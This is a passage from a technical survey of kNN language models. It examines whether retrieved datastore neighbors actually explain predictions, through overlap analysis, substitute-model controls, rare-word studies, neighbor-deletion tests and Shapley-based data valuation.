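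On average, retrieval made the prediction of a token slightly worse when the token appeared in none of the chunks, but helped at every length of overlap, including very short ones. With an overlap of five tokens, the average loss (the negative log probability) was 6 percent of the loss for tokens without overlap. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) also studied RETRO and found that its gain correlated more closely with the number of shared tokens than with the distance between embeddings.

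RETRO processes retrieved text very differently from a kNN-LM, so these numbers don't apply directly to kNN-LMs. But they show that an eight-word limit can still leave plenty of useful word overlap. On PG-19, 85 percent of the gain remained without long shared phrases or the text around them, and short shared phrases may account for some of that.

The neighbors that Drozdov and colleagues printed from the filtered book datastore support this reading in part. One query ends in "laying his hand", and the correct next word is "affectionately". The nearest neighbor also ends in "laying his hand" but continues with "on", while the eleventh has the same ending and the correct next word. Another query ends in "thronged from pit to", followed by "gallery". The sixth neighbor ends in "swept alike from stall to" and has the same next word and construction, but it shares hardly any words with the query.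 The third query is about floating down a "historic" stream. The neighbor with the correct next word ranks 42nd and describes two small craft on a "majestic" stream. In all three cases the nearest neighbor had the wrong next word, so showing only the top passage would have hidden any support that retrieval gave the correct word.

Removing the overlaps also made vector distance less useful for setting λ. On WikiText-103, setting λ by distance lowered test perplexity by 0.62 with the full datastore but by only 0.02 with the filtered one. On PG-19, the improvement fell from 0.35 to 0.19. This suggests that in the Wikipedia experiment, a very small distance was useful mainly as a sign that the search had found a partly repeated passage.

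### Why matching phrases is not enough

Khandelwal and colleagues mixed n-gram models with their base model on WikiText-103 and improved validation perplexity by only about 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 points for the datastore. An n-gram model is much simpler than the datastore method. It counts which words followed each short sequence in a stored text and predicts the next word from those counts. If shared phrases account for so much of the datastore's gain, n-gram models should achieve a similar gain.

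The two results are compatible because an n-gram model uses matches differently from the vector search. It treats every occurrence of the same final words alike, whereas the vector search can rank them. Given "impact on the", an n-gram model would count the passages on rugby, on games and on a local club equally. An n-gram model also ignores everything before the last few words. The 37-word run in the Anzac Day paragraph ends well before the word to be predicted, so a model that looked at only the last five words could not use it. A long shared run often identifies a useful passage, but the search does more than match the end of the text.

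The figure of 0.2 also reflects the scale of the experiment. *Infini-gram* (2024) points out that earlier tests of n-gram models used only about 100 million tokens of reference text. Its own n-gram model has no fixed limit on the length of a match and uses up to 5 trillion tokens of reference text. The paper reports that adding this model significantly improved neural models of up to 70 billion parameters. Exact matching can evidently contribute much more when there is far more text to match against. The 2019 comparison supports only the conclusion that n-gram counts from the same small corpus could not replace the vector search.

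### Neighbors from the same type of document

A neighbor's source can matter even when its distance is known. In *Capturing Structural Locality in Non-parametric Language Models*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) use "structural locality" to mean the way texts fall into groups, such as articles on similar subjects or files in one software project. In an experiment on WikiText-103, they labeled each neighbor by whether its article shared a category with the query's article and whether the two sections had the same title.

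At equal distances, neighbors from the same category of article as the query generally carried the correct next word more often. The base model's distance therefore did not fully capture the information about document type that was relevant to the prediction. The very closest neighbors showed no clear trend, and a smaller distance did not always mean a better chance of the correct word.

Xu and colleagues then corrected the distances. Each of the four possible labels got its own linear formula for converting the original distance into a new one, with seven adjustable numbers in total. Test perplexity fell from 19.94 to 19.16. (Both figures are higher than in the original experiment because they scored each section of an article separately.)

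In one example, the query is a passage on typhoon forecasts that ends in "the group raised their", and the next word is "forecast". Two neighbors initially had almost the same weight. The first, at 5.4 percent, came from a section on forecasts in another typhoon article and was also followed by "forecast". The second, at 4.9 percent, came from an article on an earthquake, ended in "who then upgraded their", and was followed by "warning". Its weight was so close to the first because it matched the grammar of the query and described a similar event. After the correction, the typhoon passage had a weight of about 19 percent and the earthquake passage about 4 percent.

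The same correction helped less with Java source code, where it lowered perplexity from 2.18 to 2.13. Neighbors from the same project or folder were already closer to the query on average, so the original distances reflected more about where a neighbor came from. Distance captures the type of document better in some datasets than in others, so a report on neighbors should record their source separately.

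### How the choice of vector changes the neighbors

All of these comparisons take the base model's distance as given, but that distance depends on which internal vector serves as the key. The 2019 experiment tested six vectors. The best was the input to the feed-forward network, the last processing step in the final layer, taken after a normalization that puts vectors on a common scale. It gave a validation perplexity of 16.06, compared with 17.07 for the model's final output. Without the normalization, the feed-forward input gave 17.06, so even a rescaling step can change which stored contexts count as near.

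Khandelwal and colleagues suggest this may be because the feed-forward network concentrates on predicting the next word, while the attention step before it does more to represent the input. If so, keys from the final output should tend to match contexts with the same likely next word, and keys from the earlier stage should tend to match contexts that are similar in other ways. This remains a conjecture, since the evidence is a difference in perplexity, not a comparison of the retrieved passages.

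A developer could make that comparison with a measure that *From Associations to Activations* (2026) applies to similarities between individual words. It is the fraction of the k nearest neighbors that are the same under two similarity measures. For a kNN-LM, the developer would run the same query against two datastores that differ only in the choice of vector. If the two lists of neighbors have few entries in common, a passage that resembles the query under one choice of vector may not resemble it under another that is just as reasonable.

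### What the reader sees and what the model encoded

The rugby passage that received 0.998 of the vote is 26 words long as printed, about 2 percent of the 1,536 or more tokens used to compute its vector. The query can be even longer, since the evaluation supplied up to 2,560 tokens of extra context. For an entry near the start of a Wikipedia article, the encoded text presumably includes part of the previous article.

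Even if "Warbrick" or "New Zealand" appears in both passages, the shared name may therefore not be why their vectors are close. The rest of the article also mentions the team, its players and its matches, and any of this could have made the vectors similar. TF-IDF's success on the last 32 tokens suggests that recent words often carry much of the relevant information, but it doesn't show that they do for a particular neighbor.

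A developer can test whether the displayed passage accounts for its retrieval by cutting the stored text down to that passage, encoding it again with the base model, and measuring its new distance to the original query. If the passage stays about as close, the displayed words are enough to account for its retrieval. If it moves far away, the developer can restore earlier text piece by piece until the distance falls again. Some of the change may come from giving the model a shorter input, so the developer should shorten several less similar passages in the same way and check whether the retrieved one is still the closest to the query.

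### Annotating neighbors by type of overlap

A few mechanical checks can replace a reader's general impression that a neighbor looks relevant:

1. Take the neighbors that make up 90 percent of the weight, or a random sample of them if the list is long.
2. Count how many final words each neighbor shares with the query.
3. Find the longest run of shared words anywhere in the two encoded contexts, and mark runs of eight or more.
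4. Measure shared vocabulary over the last 32 tokens with TF-IDF, and have a person judge whether the subject is the same without seeing the next words.
5. Record whether the two texts come from the same document, category or type of section.
6. Note whether the contexts break off at the same point in a grammatical construction, and whether the neighbor carries the predicted token.

A neighbor can match in several ways at once, so the annotation should keep all the results instead of assigning each passage to one class. If a neighbor has the right next token but passes no other check, the annotation should label it "same next token only". Such a neighbor still adds to the token's probability, but its text gives the reader little reason to expect that token.

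Researchers should then run the same checks on stored contexts that ranked much lower, particularly ones with the same final words or the same next token as the query. Any two English passages have something in common, so a shared feature helps explain a neighbor's rank only if it is less common among the lower-ranked contexts. In the rugby example, the passage about games is such a control. It has the longer matching ending and the correct next word, so a display that highlighted those two features in the higher-ranked passage would be highlighting the wrong ones.

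## Testing whether the gain comes from the retrieved contexts

A datastore may lower perplexity for reasons other than the retrieved contexts, even when a neighbor closely resembles the query and supplies most of a token's probability. A kNN-LM averages two predictions, and averaging the predictions of two models often beats either model alone because they make different mistakes. The kNN-LM also computes its neighbor prediction from a different internal vector than the one the base model predicts with, and it finds neighbors only approximately. Any of these could lower perplexity even if the stored passages mattered little.

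Researchers separate these causes by building systems that keep one feature of a kNN-LM and drop the others. Such controls matter most for the original WikiText-103 result, because its datastore held only text that the base model had already trained on. In 2023, Xu and colleagues studied why retrieval helps even in this case.

### The datastore as a second output layer

In its last step, a neural language model compares the context vector with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, and a function called softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that they add up to 1. Xu and colleagues pointed out that the neighbor vote has the same form:

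p_LM(y|x) ∝ exp(w_y · h)

p_kNN(y|x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, q)/τ), summed over the neighbors i whose value is y

Here w_y is the learned vector for token y, the dot is the inner product (a measure of how well two vectors align), and τ is the temperature. The base model computes both h and q from the current context, taking h from the output of its last feed-forward network and q from one step earlier, after attention.

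Written this way, the datastore is a very large output layer. The 268-million-weight base model had an output layer with one vector for each of the roughly 33,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The datastore held nearly 150 million vectors, or several thousand per vocabulary token on average. The datastore and the output layer also take different internal vectors as input and measure similarity differently, and the datastore uses only the nearest 1,024 entries. An experimenter can change each of these separately.

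### Replacing the datastore with a trained matrix

Xu and colleagues froze the base model and trained a second output matrix on the same text. Like the original output layer, this matrix had one vector per vocabulary token, but its input was the attention vector q. It used no stored text at prediction time. They also tried a version that took h as input, and several other substitutes. All the mixtures in this table use the same base model, and the datastores use inner products.

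| Mixed with the base model | Vector it reads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 21.75 |
| Datastore | attention (q) | 19.10 |
| Trained matrix | attention (q) | 20.35 |
| Datastore | feed-forward output (h) | 21.10 |
| Trained matrix | feed-forward output (h) | 20.69 |
| A second language model | its own | 18.94 |
| A model overfitted to the corpus | its own | 21.73 |

The matrix that took the attention vector as input recovered 1.40 of the 2.65 points gained with the datastore, or 53 percent (the authors give about 55). On its own, this matrix predicted worse than the base model (22.58), so the improvement came from combining predictions from two different representations of the same context. When both components used h, the trained matrix, with 33,000 learned vectors, did better than the datastore of 150 million stored contexts.

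The rest of the gain was harder to reproduce. Giving each token up to nine learned vectors left perplexity between 20.40 and 20.70, no better than with one. But perplexity kept improving almost linearly as the researchers used larger random samples of the datastore, with little sign of leveling off at 90 percent. The remaining gain may require the stored contexts, or training may fail to make good use of the extra vectors. The researchers suspect that the vectors for the same word end up close together.

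They also suspected a limit in the base model's output layer. A layer that turns 1,024 numbers into 33,000 scores cannot produce every possible set of probabilities. A datastore might avoid this limit, which is known as the softmax bottleneck. Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this with their own base model in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*. They kept the output layer fixed and searched for input vectors that made it imitate the kNN-LM's predictions. The imitation reached a perplexity of 16.76, compared with 16.92 for the kNN-LM and 20.13 for the base model. The output layer can therefore express these predictions, but the earlier layers do not produce the right vectors. Chiang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the reason is unclear.

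Chiang and colleagues then trained a small network to predict each stored token from its key. Mixing its predictions with the base model's lowered perplexity to 18.68, which achieved 45 percent of the gain from retrieval with less than 4 percent of the datastore's storage. On an artificial task, the network did better than the datastore. They fine-tuned a model on sentences of the form "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery" and tested it on sentences without the irrelevant clause. Perplexity was 19.66 for the fine-tuned model alone, 17.69 with a datastore and 10.76 with the small network. So even where retrieval helps a model ignore irrelevant detail, a network trained on the same keys and values may help more.

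### Second models and memorized text

Adding a second language model with the same architecture but a different random starting point lowered perplexity to 18.94, slightly more than the datastore did. By the calculation that gives the trained matrix 53 percent, this model recovers 106 percent of the gain. But the datastore must contribute something beyond the averaging that additional models of this kind provide. Xu and colleagues compared groups of up to four components, and a group that included a datastore did considerably better than a group of the same size made up only of language models.

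The 55 and 106 percent figures measure how well one component can stand in for another. As the 106 percent shows, they are not shares of the gain due to each component, since the benefits of two substitutes can overlap.

Another possible explanation is that the datastore retains the training text better than the base model does. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training a model without dropout, the usual practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training to discourage memorization. The model eventually predicted every token of the training text perfectly, but its perplexity on validation text was 28.59, far worse than the ordinary model's 17.96. Combining its predictions with the ordinary model's improved the ordinary model's perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore.

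Xu and colleagues repeated the test with a more heavily overfitted model, whose own perplexity was about 1,700. Mixing it in improved the base model's perplexity by 0.02 points. Memorizing text in the weights evidently helps much less than storing it in a datastore. Khandelwal and colleagues conjecture that memorization damages a model's ability to recognize similar contexts, whereas a datastore keeps every example and leaves that ability intact. But the memorizing model changed both how the examples were stored and how well similar contexts could be recognized, so the test cannot show how much each matters.

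Xu and colleagues also rejected several hypotheses about how the vote reshapes probabilities. The vote assigns zero probability to most of the vocabulary, but setting the base model's unlikely tokens to zero and mixing the result back in brought no improvement. Restricting the base model to the tokens that the search retrieved, while ignoring their distances, helped by at most 0.5 points. The search therefore finds useful candidate words, but most of its benefit also depends on how close each context is. Combining two measures of similarity made no difference, and neither did training a new model on the base model's probabilities instead of single correct tokens.

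### Exact search and approximate search

Comparing a query with every key would take too long, so kNN-LMs usually rely on approximate search. The original system sorted the keys into 4,096 clusters and searched only 32 of them for each query. It also compressed each key to 64 bytes. As a result, it can miss some true nearest neighbors and misjudge the distance to those it finds.

Exact search predicted worse than approximate search, contrary to what Xu and colleagues expected. Perplexity was 19.17 when both the neighbors and the distances were approximate, 19.67 when only the distances were exact, and 19.74 when both were exact. They suggest that approximation acts as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The datastore repeats the base model's own training text, so a less exact search may keep the model from relying too heavily on particular examples.

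Part of this result depends on the temperature, which was 1 in all three cases. When the authors tuned the temperature with the full datastore, exact distances did better than approximate ones for the same neighbors, but exact neighbors still did somewhat worse than approximate neighbors. Khandelwal and colleagues had found that exact distances lowered validation perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06 even without a tuned temperature. The finding about which neighbors the search selects is therefore more robust, though it rests on one base model.

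The passages used in a prediction may therefore not be the closest ones in the datastore. An exact search run afterward could return contexts that the prediction didn't use, so an interface that presents neighbors as an explanation should show the neighbors and distances the system used. Closer contexts would not necessarily have produced a better prediction. Xu and colleagues found that approximate neighbors helped more with words that occur in many different contexts, while exact neighbors worked better for predictable words such as "Francisco", which mostly follows "San".

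### Changing the stored text

Another control keeps the retrieval method and changes the text in the datastore. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it datastores of different sizes. Perplexity fell steadily as the datastore grew, from 19.59 without one to 13.73 with about 3 billion tokens. The base model and its vectors stayed the same, so the added text must account for the continued improvement.

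A model trained on all 3 billion tokens reached only 15.17, so searching the text worked better than training on it. But this compares a mixture of two predictors with a single one. A fairer baseline would be the small model combined with the one trained on 3 billion tokens, given how much a second language model helped on WikiText-103.

Geng and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, a datastore of either mathematics textbooks or Wikipedia, news and reviews. With the matching datastore, perplexity fell from 9.70 to 9.32 on Wikipedia text and from 5.36 to 5.22 on textbooks. With the wrong datastore, it rose to 10.37 and 6.03, respectively. Part of this increase comes from the setup, since the lowest λ they considered was 0.1 and the system could not ignore a useless datastore. Still, whether a second reading of the context helps clearly depends on the kind of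 text in the datastore, though an output matrix trained on the wrong subject would presumably do badly too.

These gains are also smaller than in 2019. The matching datastore lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 4 percent for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and by 8 percent for Llama-2-7B, compared with 14 percent in the original experiment. Xu and colleagues also found that better base models gained less, which leaves less improvement for the neighbors to explain. In their tests, perplexity fell by 19 percent for a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters and by 8 percent for one with 774 million.

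### Training a network to imitate the vote

More recently, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, replaced the datastore with a network trained to reproduce its retrieval distributions. They ran a search for every position in WikiText-103, excluding the stored copy of that position, and recorded the resulting distribution. They then trained a 124-million-parameter transformer both to output these distributions and to predict the next token. At prediction time, they mixed its output with the base model's, without searching the datastore. The last column of the table gives the result of continuing to train the whole base model on WikiText-103 instead.

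| Base model | Alone | With a datastore | With the imitating network | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 24.89 | 15.62 | 13.36 | 14.76 |
| GPT2-XL | 14.39 | 11.30 | 10.93 | 10.16 |

OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data, so this text was new to both base models, and access to it clearly helped them. But two methods that train weights on the text did better than retrieving it, so most or all of the average gain seems possible without retrieving anything at prediction time.

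The imitating network's advantage over retrieval is uncertain. Cao and colleagues tuned the weight given to their network but fixed the corresponding weight for the datastore, λ, at 0.25. Nishida and colleagues, whose GPT2-XL started from almost the same perplexity, reached 10.74 with a datastore, lower than the imitating network's 10.93. The imitating network also learned from retrieved neighbors, so although the system can predict without them, they may have been essential to its training.

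*MLP Memory* (2025) describes a similar substitute that reads the base model's own context vector. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scaled the approach up to a datastore of 207 billion tokens and imitating networks of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Adding the largest network to a 410-million-parameter model raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34, about the same score as a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family. The comparison was with ordinary models, so it does not show how well actual retrieval from a datastore of that size would have performed.

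These systems also show that a model can keep the benefit of retrieval but lose the explanation. For each position, Wei and colleagues saved only the tokens that received votes and their probabilities, about 65 pairs on average, and not the contexts the votes came from. The finished network can raise a token's probability much as the neighbors would have, but there is no retrieved passage to explain the increase.

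### From an average gain to a single prediction

None of these substitutes changes how a kNN-LM computes a given prediction. In the rugby example, the neighbors supplied 73 percent of the probability of "development", and that would be true even if a trained matrix could reproduce the entire average gain. So although the controls show what could have replaced the neighbors, they don't show that the system ignored them.

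An average can also hide large differences between tokens. A trained matrix might recover half of the gain by slightly improving predictions of thousands of common words, while doing nothing for the few predictions that depend on a near-copy in the datastore. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on this by calculating the perplexity of a system that always chooses whichever component gives the correct token the higher probability. No real system can do this, since it requires knowing the answer. Perplexity would be 14.23 with the datastore and 16.95 with the trained matrix. The neighbors therefore improve some predictions that the matrix does not, though a second language model comes close, at 14.98.

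A developer could apply the same control to one prediction by training a substitute matrix, mixing it with the base model, and checking the probability of "development". If the probability rose about as much as it does with the datastore, the increase would not show that the system needed to retrieve the passage about the rugby team, even though that passage received nearly the entire vote. If it stayed near the base model's 0.124, the datastore would have provided something that this substitute could not. Because the matrix trains on the same passage, neither outcome would show where the knowledge originally came from.

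### The dispute over rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues concluded in 2019 that retrieval helps most with rare patterns, such as facts, names and sentences that nearly repeat the training text. This would make retrieved contexts more useful as explanations, because readers most want to see a source for rare facts. But they based the conclusion on cases selected because retrieval did well, which excludes the rare words on which retrieval failed.

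Nishida and colleagues tested the claim across a whole test text, using GPT2-XL and their new split of WikiText-103. They grouped tokens by how often each occurs in the datastore and averaged the probabilities that the neighbors and the base model gave to the correct token. The neighbors' average was lower than the base model's for tokens stored fewer than about 100,000 times, and the gap was especially large below 1,000. The neighbors matched or exceeded the base model only for more frequent tokens. Results for GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large were consistent with these. The table shows four of the tokens, averaged over all their occurrences in the test text.

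| Correct token | Times stored | Neighbors alone | Base model alone | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 60% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 99% |

With λ at 0.25, retrieval raises the average probability of "song" from 0.421 to 0.447 and lowers that of "recommendation" from 0.309 to 0.236.

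The hit rate is how often the correct token appears among the retrieved neighbors. With 1,024 neighbors, it was close to 100 percent for tokens stored at least 100,000 times, but below 50 percent for tokens stored fewer than 10 times. With 16 neighbors, it was below 50 percent for tokens stored fewer than 10,000 times. When the correct token is not retrieved, interpolation with λ = 0.25 reduces the language model's probability for it by a quarter.

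A hit may not help much either. "Recommendation" appeared among the neighbors 57 percent of the time, but its share of the vote averaged only 1.6 percent overall, or about 3 percent when it did appear. Retrieving more neighbors raises the hit rate but also brings in more competing words. A word stored five times can fill at most 5 of the 1,024 places, so it can get a large share only if its entries are much closer to the query than the others. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues ensured that the correct answer was always among the neighbors. Llama-3-8B's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, rose from 23.64 to 46.40, so it still failed on more than half.

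### Why the search misses rare words

Nishida and colleagues looked for reasons in the datastore and measured three properties of each token's entries. For the one they call sparsity, they measured the distance from each of a token's keys to the center of those keys, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result was higher for rare tokens. They took this to mean that rare tokens' keys are more scattered and harder to find. Strictly, the ratio measures how uneven the distances are, so keys that all lay equally far from the center would score zero, however far that was.

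Contamination is the fraction of a token's entries whose nearest other entry carries a different token. Most entries for tokens stored fewer than 10 times had such a neighbor. Some contamination is unavoidable, since a token stored only once has no other entry of its own. But it still affects prediction, because a query close to a contaminated entry is also close to entries that raise the probability of other tokens.

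The last property is quantization error, the difference between an original key and the compressed version used in the search. Compression distorted the keys of rare tokens more, and tokens with larger errors tended to benefit less from retrieval, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). This relation is also in tension with Xu and colleagues' finding that approximate neighbors did better than exact ones, particularly for longer tokens, which tend to be less common. Repeating the search for rare tokens with uncompressed keys would show directly how much compression reduces the benefit of retrieval for them.

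### Can both claims about rare words be right?

Nishida and colleagues note several limits to their result. They studied tokens instead of whole words, so a rare word may consist of common tokens. Their base models, unlike the original system's, had not been trained on Wikipedia, and they left testing the original setup for future work. They also compared arithmetic means of probabilities, whereas perplexity depends on the geometric mean.

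The difference between the arithmetic and geometric means could matter a great deal. Suppose a rare word occurs twice. The base model gives it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, while the neighbors give it 0 and 0.5. With λ at 0.25, the final probabilities are 0.675 and 0.1325. The arithmetic mean falls from 0.455 to 0.404, so retrieval appears to have hurt. But the geometric mean rises from 0.095 to 0.299, and perplexity on the two occurrences drops from 10.5 to 3.3. At this λ, retrieval can lower a token's probability by at most a quarter, but it can multiply a very small probability many times.

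Retrieval could therefore improve perplexity on rare words even while lowering their average probability. Calculating perplexity separately for each frequency group would show whether this happens with real rare words. The same asymmetry helps explain how a datastore can lower overall perplexity even though the neighbors do worse than the base model on most tokens.

The examples from 2019 are still successes, and the later averages don't rule out more of them. But the averages do undermine the expectation that a rare name or fact will usually have a supporting passage among its neighbors, since for the rarest tokens the correct word was missing from the list of neighbors more than half the time.

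## Removing neighbors to test an explanation

The retrieval share describes how the system built a prediction from the neighbors it had, but a reader looking at a retrieved passage usually wants to know whether the system would have predicted the same word without it. The direct way to find out is to remove the passage and predict again.

### The procedure

1. Record the final probability of every token of interest, and which token ranks first.
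2. Delete one entry from the datastore.
3. Search again with the same query. The entry that had just missed the list takes the free place, so there are still k neighbors.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and mix the new vote with the base model's prediction as before.
5. Compare the probabilities and the top-ranked token with those recorded at the start.

The deletion effect is the change in a token's probability when a neighbor is removed. Measuring it takes little compute because the query and the base model's prediction stay the same. A developer can test all k neighbors with a single search by retrieving k + 1 and leaving out each of the first k in turn. This also avoids rebuilding an approximate search index, which could change the other neighbors for reasons unrelated to the deletion. If the system sets λ by the distance to the nearest neighbor, the developer also has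 to recompute λ after deleting that neighbor.

### A worked example

Suppose a context ends in "She caught the early train to". The system retrieves four neighbors, with a temperature of 1 and λ = 0.25, and the base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40. The neighbors are at distances 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and their next words are "Paris", "Paris", "Lyon" and "Paris". The next nearest entry, at distance 3.2, has the next word "Lyon" but is not retrieved.

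The exponential turns the four distances into weights of 0.474, 0.287, 0.174 and 0.064. Paris gets 0.826 of the total weight, so its final probability is 0.25 × 0.826 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.506. The nearest neighbor contributes 0.25 × 0.474 = 0.118 to that sum.

After the neighbor is deleted, the Lyon entry at a distance of 3.2 joins the list. The weights are now 0.497, 0.301, 0.111 and 0.091, and Paris gets 0.608 of the total weight. The final probability of Paris falls by 0.054 to 0.452. This drop is less than half of what the deleted neighbor had contributed.

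The drop is smaller because the neighbors always share out the same total, λ. When one leaves, the others take over its weight, and some of them carry the same token. If neighbor i carries the token and nothing takes its place, the drop is

λwᵢ × (1 − p_kNN) / (1 − wᵢ)

The fraction is the weight of the opposing neighbors divided by the weight of all the neighbors that remain. Here it is 0.174/0.526, or about a third, which would make the drop 0.039. The Lyon entry that joins the list adds the other 0.015. If the new entry had carried Paris, the drop would have been only 0.032.

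The fraction equals 1 only when no other neighbor carries the token, and it is zero when all of them do. In the translation example where all eight neighbors supplied "military", deleting any one of them would leave the vote unanimous unless the ninth entry, which would replace it, carried a different word. The eight neighbors together supplied the entire probability, but perhaps none was individually necessary.

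Deleting a dominant neighbor can change a prediction less than its weight suggests, because the remaining neighbors may support the same word. The rugby passage had 0.998 of the vote, and all the passages supporting "development" together also had 0.998. Because these figures are rounded, anywhere from 60 to 100 percent of the remaining vote could have gone to other words. Deleting the rugby passage would therefore lower the probability of "development" from 0.34 to somewhere between 0.09 and 0.19. The vote would then depend on passages that hardly counted before. The passage about the Glebe club, for example, would go from 0.012 percent of the vote to about 6 percent.

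Whether a drop in a token's probability changes the top-ranked token depends on the probabilities of its rivals. If the base model gives Lyon a probability of 0.30, Paris stays in first place after the deletion. If it gives Lyon 0.50, Paris leads Lyon 0.506 to 0.419 before the deletion and trails 0.452 to 0.473 after it. The deletion lowers Paris's probability by 0.054 in both cases, so a report should include both the change in probability and whether the top-ranked token changed.

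### Comparing with a random neighbor

Removing any neighbor shifts the weights of the others, so a deletion test should compare the effect of removing one neighbor with the effect of removing others from the same retrieved list. Random entries from the whole datastore make a poor baseline because deleting an entry outside the list doesn't change the prediction. In a datastore of 100 million entries, a random entry has about one chance in 100,000 of being among 1,024 retrieved neighbors.

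In the Paris example, removing one of the four neighbors at random lowers the probability of Paris by 0.018 on average, so the nearest neighbor has about three times the average effect. A stricter comparison uses only neighbors with the same token. Removing one of the other two Paris neighbors lowers the probability by 0.022 on average.

Long lists with nearly equal weights will usually fail this test. If all the weights are equal, removing the top passage has no more effect than removing one in the middle with the same token. The developer can still delete groups of neighbors, such as all those from one article, and compare the effect with that of deleting random groups of the same size and total weight.

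### Copies protect each other

Deleting neighbors one at a time gives misleading results when the datastore contains near-duplicates. Suppose the datastore has a second copy of the nearest Paris entry, also at distance 1. The list is then Paris, Paris, Paris, Lyon, and the final probability of Paris is 0.519. Deleting either copy lowers it by only 0.013, but deleting both lowers it by 0.067, more than twice the sum of the two separate effects. Five copies would fill the list, and deleting one would have no effect because the fifth would take its place.

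The problem is clearest in a classifier that reports only the winning label. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) scored each point of a small dataset by leave-one-out, which means deleting one item and measuring the change. Only three points had a nonzero score. After the researchers copied every point once, all the scores were zero, although the data contained the same information as before. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) reports the same pattern for a small neural network. Removing one point from a cluster did not move the network's decision boundary, and only the point with no others close to it had a nonzero score.

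Deletion tests on Wikipedia text are prone to this problem because the benchmark contains so much repeated text. The remedy is to find the near-copies of a passage, for example by looking for long runs of shared words, and delete them together. To make the datastore smaller, He et al. merged nearby entries with the same next token into one entry, weighted by the number it replaced. This could help because deleting a merged entry removes the whole group at once, but its key averages several contexts and no longer corresponds to one readable passage.

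### Averaging over every possible datastore

When two entries are identical and either is enough to produce the right answer, leave-one-out gives both a value of zero. Each entry's Shapley value, which averages its effect over all subsets of the datastore, is ½, because adding the entry makes the answer right only if its copy is absent.

The table compares this measure with the other two for the Paris example. The Shapley values are calculated on the assumption that a system with an empty datastore would output the base model's 0.40.

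| Distance | Token | Supplied to Paris | Change in p(Paris) if deleted | Shapley value for Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | 0.118 | −0.054 | 0.088 |
| 1.5 | Paris | 0.072 | −0.031 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Lyon | 0 | +0.029 | −0.066 |
| 3 | Paris | 0.016 | −0.014 | 0.047 |
| 3.2 | Lyon | 0 | 0 | −0.035 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.106, which is how much the whole datastore raised the probability of Paris above 0.40. But the last row is a problem for explaining this particular prediction. The Lyon entry at 3.2 has a negative value, even though the system never retrieved it and deleting it would not change the prediction. The value is negative because the system would have used the entry if some of the closer ones had been missing. A Shapley value describes an entry's usefulness across the real datastore and many hypothetical ones.

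Advocates of the Shapley value wanted a fair way to value data, which is a different goal from testing an explanation. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) starts from three conditions: an item that never changes the result gets a value of zero, two interchangeable items get the same value, and an item's values for separate predictions add up. Leave-one-out meets all three, although Ghorbani and Zou claim that only the Shapley formula does, up to a constant factor. The Shapley value differs from leave-one-out by meeting a fourth condition, which Zhang and colleagues list with the others, that the values of all the items must add up to the total effect of the data. Leave-one-out values need not do so. In the Paris example, they add up to 0.070, while the total effect is 0.106. In Ghorbani and Zou's tests with deliberately mislabeled training examples, Shapley values exposed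 the bad labels sooner than leave-one-out, which did about as well as inspecting examples at random on two of the three models.

Irrelevant data can distort Shapley values, and most of a datastore is irrelevant to any one query. When Zhang and colleagues added points with random labels to their dataset, the total Shapley value of the original points fell by over 25 percent. They favor the Banzhaf value, which did not change when they added the noise. It gives every subset equal weight instead of emphasizing the very small and very large ones. Cluster size also matters. In *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, points in larger clusters received smaller Shapley values, so a fact repeated in fifty passages can look unimportant unless their values are added together.

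### Making the calculation affordable

Five entries have 32 subsets, and each further entry doubles the number. Most kinds of model must also be retrained for every subset. A nearest-neighbor vote needs no training, and *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact shortcut for votes in which all k neighbors count equally.

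The shortcut works because many entries are interchangeable. If two entries are next to each other when sorted by distance and carry the same token, adding either one to a subset that contains neither gives the same vote, so their Shapley values are equal. Values can differ only where the token changes along the sorted list, and one pass from the farthest entry to the nearest computes all of them. For N entries, the time needed grows with N log N rather than 2^N.

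A kNN-LM weights its neighbors by distance, which breaks this symmetry. For weighted votes, the running time of Jia and colleagues' exact method grows as Nᵏ, which is infeasible at k = 1,024. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024) reduces this to N² by rounding the weights to a fixed set of values and scoring only whether the correct label wins. That score leaves out the rescaling step, so the values cannot be read as parts of a token's probability. For a datastore of 100 million entries, N² is still 10¹⁶, though Jia and colleagues showed that the nearest entries are enough for a good approximation.

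### Crediting the prompt of an ordinary model

*TokenShapley* applies the 2024 algorithm to a much smaller datastore. An ordinary language model answers a question from documents in its prompt, and the aim is to find which parts of the documents led to a given word of the answer.

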